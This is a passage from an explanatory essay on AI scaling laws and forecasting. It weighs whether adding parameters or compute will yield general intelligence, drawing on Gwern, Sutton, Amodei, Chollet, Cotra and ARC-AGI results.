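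The low figure for loss is consistent with its success within single families, because these models came from six families with different training text and post-training. Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores, since a method can put 18 models in the right order without showing whether the best will solve 20% of the problems or 60%.

### A threshold that moved from 20 to 79 billion

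Forecasting the size at which a behaviour changes is even harder. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied small models working as agents. When a call to an outside tool fails, the agent's software normally adds the call and its error message to the model's input. In all six models tested, this made an exact repeat of the call more likely, even though it should discourage one. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the input, where the model could copy it.

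The effect was weaker in larger models, so Gumaan fitted a straight line to the size of the effect against the logarithm of parameter count. The line reached zero at 37.6 billion parameters, about 22 times the size of the largest model in the study. When Gumaan refitted the line with each model left out in turn, it reached zero at between 20 and 79 billion parameters.

Gumaan published the number to argue against using it. On a logarithmic scale, a small change in slope moves a distant crossing point by tens of billions of parameters. The six models came from four families, so differences in training text also affected the slope. The results support the claim that larger models of the same family repeat failed calls less often, but they aren't enough to determine how large a model would have to be to stop.

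### Finnveden's forecasts and PaLM

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried a similar extrapolation over a much wider range of tasks. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he plotted the test scores of the eight GPT-3 models against loss and fitted S-shaped curves to them. He used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to work out how many parameters and how much text a future model would need to reach each loss.

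*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared PaLM's scores with the earlier curves, using a loss estimated from the model's size and amount of training text because Google hadn't reported it. Scores on common-sense reasoning and reading tasks were on trend. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were above it, while those on question answering, sentence completion and a test of resolving pronouns were below. The average score was almost exactly on trend.

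Finnveden didn't rely much on that average because it depended on how he had grouped and weighted the tests. He also expected two years of better methods to have put PaLM above the curves, so a result on the curves was slightly disappointing. His estimate of PaLM's loss used the 2020 laws, which DeepMind had just shown to be a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and training data. Several of the tests were nearly solved, which left little room for a forecast to be wrong. The check supports the general direction of his forecasts better than it supports any individual curve.

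### Comparing parameters with the brain

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, Ajeya Cotra used parameter counts to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive. According to *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, she estimated a 10% chance by 2031. Epoch AI's summary describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress, so the forecast depends on how much compute is needed and when somebody will be able to afford it.

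Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the compute. One assumes that the model would need about as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A scaling law then gives the amount of training data a model of that size would need, and hence the compute. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the method as estimating what it would cost to train a model as large as a human brain.

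DeepMind's Chinchilla results raised the estimated data requirement for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion data points to 21.2 trillion. In the discussion below his PaLM post, Finnveden put the new figures into his own copy of Cotra's model and found that the median compute for this anchor rose about 300-fold.

The same results had the opposite effect on Finnveden's kind of forecast, bringing it forward because it tied ability to loss. If developers can reach a given loss with less compute, they should reach a given test score sooner. Cotra's anchor tied ability to size, and a model that must have as many parameters as the brain has synapses now needs far more training text, which pushed that forecast back.

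Small models that match PaLM, such as Qwen3-4B, have made the assumption of a fixed size harder to defend. Mixture-of-experts models also make it unclear whether to compare the brain's synapses with a model's total parameters or its active ones.

Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that it was still useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. This claim is more modest than a single date, and a 300-fold change in one estimate is less likely to undermine it. Cotra's choice of compute as the main quantity has also held up better than the comparison with synapses. Her 10% estimate can't be proved right or wrong by whether the event happens, since it allows for either result.

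### From parameters to compute and measured ability

Forecasters now rely much less on parameter counts, because a count leaves out the amount of training text, is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, and often isn't published. Training compute combines model size and the amount of text in one number, and it is closer to what a developer pays for. Krajewski et al. and Zhang, Jin et al. both use it as their main measure of scale.

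Compute is also an imperfect predictor, because better methods change what a given amount of it can achieve. For example, mathematics scores kept passing Zhang, Jin and colleagues' limit. Some researchers therefore start from measured ability. Ruan and colleagues (2024), cited by Patel and colleagues, used public models' scores on many tests to place the models on a common scale of ability. This works because models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and it doesn't require knowing a model's size.

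A forecaster can extend the trend in an index over time or against compute. The forecast includes the effects of better text, post-training and design, as long as these keep improving at the same rate. Because the trend combines all these effects, it can't show how much of the improvement came from adding parameters. An index also needs tests that the best models haven't yet solved, and a lack of them was already a problem for Finnveden with PaLM.

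## Does scale alone yield general intelligence?

Google took PaLM's BIG-bench results as a sign that improvement from scale had not yet levelled off. Some researchers go much further and expect continued scaling to produce general intelligence. The narrowest version of this claim is that developers need only add parameters and otherwise train the same kind of network in the same way. A broader version includes any use of more compute, such as training on more text, doing more reinforcement learning or letting the model reason longer before it answers. Many critics accept that general intelligence requires large amounts of compute, but think it also requires at least one new idea.

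Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla scaling law implies that adding parameters to PaLM without more text would have lowered even its training loss very little, so it is hard to argue that parameters alone yield general intelligence. The serious disagreement is over whether more compute is enough or new ideas are needed.

### What would count as general intelligence?

People who disagree about scale often have different goals in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a person can, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, with no need for a body. The definition concerns what the system can do, and Amodei allows that its architecture or training might differ from that of today's models. The arrival of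 powerful AI therefore wouldn't by itself show that scale had been enough.

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, set different conditions for general intelligence. An agent must be able to perform unlimited tasks, generate new tasks to suit its situation, choose tasks according to its own values, and use a model of the world that reflects reality. A program that only waits for requests would not meet these conditions, however well it carried them out.

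François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, separates skill from the ability to acquire new skills. In his view, a chess program can be extremely skilled without being at all intelligent, because its developers supplied the skill through programming or training. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something it wasn't prepared for.

A system could therefore meet Amodei's definition and fail Chollet's if it outperformed experts in most fields but needed vast amounts of practice to learn each new one.

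### The lesson from chess, Go and speech

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake specialised ones. He says researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term but eventually holds progress back.

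The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed methods for detecting edges and shapes.

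This is good evidence that betting against computation has often been a mistake. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each example is a fairly narrow problem with a clear measure of success. Sutton also makes no claim about parameter counts. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation, and a search program can do so without adding parameters.

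Language models may not follow Sutton's advice. They have very little built-in knowledge of grammar or facts, which fits the lesson. But they learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. He later criticised language models on similar grounds.

### Does good enough prediction require understanding?

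The best-known statement of the scaling claim for neural networks is Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3. In his strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one but can then scale up each one.

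To explain why predicting text might be enough, Gwern follows a model through its training, measuring its loss in bits per character:

- A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5.
- Learning words and punctuation brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words occur together brings it below 3.
- At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a few sentences in a row can sound human.
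- People reach about 0.7 bits.

The later gains are small but important. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" wastes one bit on a sentence of about 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it barely affects the average. Mistakes such as describing a character as alive and then dead ten sentences later affect it even less. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people must consist of errors like these, so a model that closed it would have to understand causes, other people's intentions and everything else the text depends on.

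The argument assumes that perfect prediction requires understanding and that training will get close enough to perfect prediction. Gwern found the first premise hard to dispute but was unconvinced by the argument for years, because the second could fail in several ways. There might be too little text for a model to learn from such faint signals. The network might be too small or have the wrong design. It might also keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without ever learning to reason. A falling average loss can't rule this out, since a model can lower it by the same small amount by reasoning better or by learning more names.

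GPT-3 changed his mind, mainly because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Its loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 nats per token compared with 2.3. He wrote that the loss had roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits per token and the formula behind the 1.73 gives nats. The correction makes GPT-3's new abilities slightly more impressive, since they came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

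Gwern also estimated that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss to 1.24. This assumes the trend continues well past about 1.7 nats, where Kaplan and colleagues had guessed it would level off. He said he didn't know which abilities the next reduction would bring and that, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either.

The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the same argument in steps, starting from the premise that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss without any conceptual advance. Its author expected larger GPT models to write text that sounded more and more like abstract reasoning, but to stay weaker at reasoning than at other tasks. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. This would be strong evidence against the prediction if the models had only become larger,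 but developers had also added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so nobody knows how far pre-training alone would have taken them.

### From more parameters to more compute of any kind

Amodei's hypothesis, which dates from 2017, is broader than Gwern's. He calls it the Big Blob of Compute hypothesis and described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement at very large scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. The list includes parameter count only as part of compute.

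Predicting text is one such objective. Reaching a goal through reinforcement learning is another, and Amodei says it scales in the same way. He cites other companies' published results, in which scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and says Anthropic sees the same pattern on many other tasks. As with PaLM's BIG-bench average, steady gains on such a trend require exponentially growing resources. Patel notes that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pre-training, so outsiders cannot check how far the trend extends.

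Amodei expects skills learned through reinforcement learning to generalise, because he saw that happen in pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things it had never been trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion. He thinks reinforcement learning is now moving from narrow tasks, such as contest problems, to a similarly broad range.

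Amodei's confidence rests mostly on the length of the trend. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes a smooth increase in ability over a decade, but concedes that its continuation is "not certain". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90% in the interview. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan that destroyed chip factories, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

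Amodei knows a great deal about unpublished results, but his company also raises money on the expectation that scaling will continue. His statement that models get better at essentially every cognitive skill anyone can measure is too strong, since McKenzie and colleagues found tasks on which larger models did worse, even if many of those trends later reversed. The hypothesis is also hard to test. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a major change in how developers train language models. If it counts as another use of compute, almost any successful method could count as support for the hypothesis after the fact. A critic could equally count that change as one of the missing ideas.

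### Can a model learn what words mean from text alone?

An older objection is that text contains only the form of language, not what words refer to. Ma and colleagues develop it from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a brain in a vat receives all its experiences from a computer. Putnam argued that the brain's word "vat" couldn't refer to real vats, because the brain had never had contact with one. Ma and colleagues argue that a language model is in the same position, since it knows words only through their relations to other words. They cite Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) to support the view that much of a model's apparent intelligence comes from readers, who find meaning in whatever it writes.

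The conclusion about scale also requires the premise that general intelligence depends on this kind of contact with the world. Ma and colleagues defend it by arguing that people learn through repeated trial and error, and that knowledge can't be separated from action. If so, a model that compresses existing text would fail in situations the text doesn't cover, and a larger one would fail in the same way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks that intelligent behaviour needs a model of how the world changes in response to actions, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn one.

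One reply, which follows from Gwern's argument, is that the people who wrote the training text had contact with the world, and their writing reflects it. Training a model to predict whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or stay frozen pushes it to represent something about freezers, even if it is trained only on text. Philosophers may dispute whether such a representation counts as meaning, but a program could meet Amodei's definition even if that question stays open. Newer systems also take in images, use tools and learn from trial and error during reinforcement learning, so the objection applies to them much less than to PaLM.

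Some of Ma and colleagues' evidence also looks weaker now. They had two copies of GPT-4 talk to each other, starting from the remark that it was hot, and the copies ended up thanking each other endlessly. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 lacked grounding. But neither copy had any purpose in the conversation, and people with nothing left to say also thank each other and say goodbye. GPT-4's low scores in mathematics seemed more serious at the time. It answered only about a quarter of the mathematics questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and its solution to an Olympiad problem was wrong. Ma and colleagues suggested that it had crammed for its exams without learning to reason. Later progress in mathematics shows that this was a weakness of GPT-4 and not a fixed limit of language models, but it does not affect the philosophical argument.

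### Will scale make models reliable?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised language models as unreliable. He argues that a system that learns statistical patterns does well on cases resembling its training data and fails unpredictably on others. More training covers more cases, but new ones keep arising. He therefore favours combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

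Results from 2024 gave some support to the doubt that scale alone is enough. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that irrelevant details lowered the mathematics scores of every model they tested, and Zhou and colleagues found that larger, instruction-trained models more often gave wrong answers instead of avoiding the question. Neither result shows that the errors will persist, and people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Reliability is a matter of degree, so the useful question is whether error rates keep falling on problems that differ from the training data.

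The objection is strongest where answers are hard to check. A program can test code or a numerical result and have the model try again if the test fails, so even an unreliable model can produce reliable work. A program can't do this for a plan whose flaws will appear only years later. Amodei's remaining doubt is about the same kind of task, though he says he already sees skills carrying over from checkable tasks to others.

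### Learning after training

The most important recent objections come from people who helped build the field. In September 2025, Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. In the description of the episode, *Richard Sutton* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel summarizes the argument as saying that these models can't learn on the job, so a new architecture is needed no matter how much they are scaled. An agent that could learn continually wouldn't need a separate training phase.

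The amount of text that models need supports part of this. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 310 million tokens, at 1.4 tokens per word. Google trained PaLM on about 2,500 times as much text, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on more than 100,000 times as much. Patel raised this gap in the interview with Amodei, arguing that if models learned as people do, companies wouldn't have to build special training environments to teach them to use Excel or a web browser.

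Amodei agrees that the difference is real and calls it a puzzle, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. Evolution gives a newborn's brain a great deal of structure, while a language model starts from random numbers, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. After training, a model can pick up a task from material in its input, which may now run to a million tokens, and he places this between long-term and short-term human learning. He says the special environments are meant to produce general skill from varied practice, much as varied web text did for GPT-2.

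This reply is plausible for tasks whose relevant history fits in the input. A person who works somewhere for years gradually changes how they think, whereas few-shot prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Whether a long enough input, perhaps with written notes, can replace that kind of learning is an empirical question that adding parameters doesn't resolve.

Patel took a position between the two. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he accepted several of Sutton's criticisms but argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. A model that has imitated human text can try things that an untrained network would never come upon, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them. If so, language models might be part of a system that learns continually, even if they can't be the whole system.

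Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, according to Gwern. His view had shifted by December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS conference that there is effectively only one internet, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software company. The supply of good text therefore can't grow as fast as compute. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, reported by The Decoder, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research. He said companies had all followed the same recipe because it worked reliably. They were still scaling up reinforcement learning, he said, but more resources no longer guaranteed a leap in ability. He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do.

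Sutskever argues that models learn much less efficiently than people and that finding out why would be worth more than another increase in size, though he doesn't claim that larger models have stopped improving. He has an interest in this too, since his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, depends on finding such an idea. The premise about text is well supported for the Chinchilla recipe, in which ten times as many parameters need ten times as much text. It is less clear that text limits compute in general, because reinforcement learning generates its own data wherever a program can check the result.

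### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist scaling

Chollet designed ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure the ability to learn new skills, so that simply training on more data would give a system little advantage. Each problem in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and needs almost no factual knowledge, so memorised answers should be of little use. In 2020 Gwern suggested that researchers create a similar test for text, because ordinary benchmarks did not measure what was new about GPT-3.

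The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive environments. The solver has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve all the environments. When it launched this version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. This fits Chollet's distinction between skill and learning ability, since the model had become very good at one kind of new puzzle without becoming good at new puzzles in general.

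In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages what stays in its input. The result shows that systems built on language models can do such tasks, and that the March scores did not reflect a permanent limit.

The result doesn't show that parameters made the difference. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, and between the two dates developers also changed post-training, the computation used for each answer and the way models keep track of long tasks. The harness alone had a large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The parameters were the same in both tests, so scaling them can't account for the 37-point difference.

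It is also unclear how well the score measures general intelligence. The newest models may be much better at learning unfamiliar rules. Developers may also have trained them on many similar environments once they knew what the test looked like, in which case the score partly reflects the kind of preparation Chollet wanted to exclude. A new version with a different format would help separate these explanations, as ARC-AGI-3 did for models that had mastered ARC-AGI-1. The foundation says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

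### A predicted wall at 95%

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) argues that scale alone can't lead to general intelligence because test scores are flattening. The essay treats a 90% score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a proxy for general intelligence. The essay's curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and levels off near 95%.

Hemant Shukla plotted several models but fixed the curve using only two, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The essay gives Claude 4.1's training compute as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an estimate because Anthropic hasn't published the figure. It gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 70B, but Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about six times as much. With that correction, the two models differ in compute by less than a factor of two instead of a factor of ten, which is far too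 narrow a range to fix the shape of a curve.

Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. The value, 0.34, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, where it describes how the loss falls with parameter count. When developers divide compute optimally between parameters and text, the reducible loss (the loss above the floor) falls as compute to the power αβ/(α+β), which is about 0.15 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.18 with Epoch's. Both values are below the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. Halving the reducible loss takes about eight times the compute at 0.34, but nearly 50 times at 0.18. A slower fall in loss would generally spread the rise in scores over a much wider range of compute.

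The ceiling comes from the choice of curve, not from the data. Shukla first tried polynomials but rejected them because they stayed below 90% and showed no scaling behaviour. He then chose a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that always levels off. The alternatives he names, such as the Gompertz curve, also level off, so the agreement among these curves at high compute isn't evidence of a ceiling.

His figures also disagree about where the ceiling is. He writes that the curve approaches a limit near 95%, but also that 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to reach 95%. He gives the slope as 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, shrinking by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. Adding up all the gains from that point gives

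12 / ln(3.6) ≈ 9.4 points

which would put the ceiling at about 99%, not 95%. By the same calculation, the next tenfold increase would add about 7 points and the one after that about 2. His summary, that each tenfold increase adds only one or two points, applies to just one stretch of his own curve.

Even an accurate curve couldn't show a limit to general intelligence, because a test has a fixed set of questions, and once models answer nearly all of them correctly, their scores no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. MMLU-Pro had few points left to gain by the end of 2025, yet scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in the following year. Using 90% as a proxy for general intelligence is also a problem. The curve reaches 90% at the same compute that Shukla assigns to Claude 4.1, so by that standard general intelligence had more or less arrived, which he denies.

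Shukla's practical advice depends much less on the curve. He expects progress from longer reasoning at the time of use, better architectures and better post-training. These changes accompanied the higher ARC scores, so he may be right that pre-training compute isn't the only route to improvement, even though his evidence for a wall is poor.

### What do forecasters expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It defined a generally intelligent system as one that performs better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier forecasting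 questions, expects it in 2047.

Multiplying the medians of the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though this method is only approximate. Amodei is far more confident, giving a 90% chance within ten years for a system whose requirements are at least as demanding in some respects. The experts may be too cautious. In another report in 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But benchmark scores can rise faster than performance at real jobs, so these results don't establish that Amodei's date is better.

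The survey asked experts when general intelligence would arrive, so its answers don't show what they think will produce it. An expert who expects scaling to succeed slowly and one who expects a new idea in the 2040s could both answer 2050.
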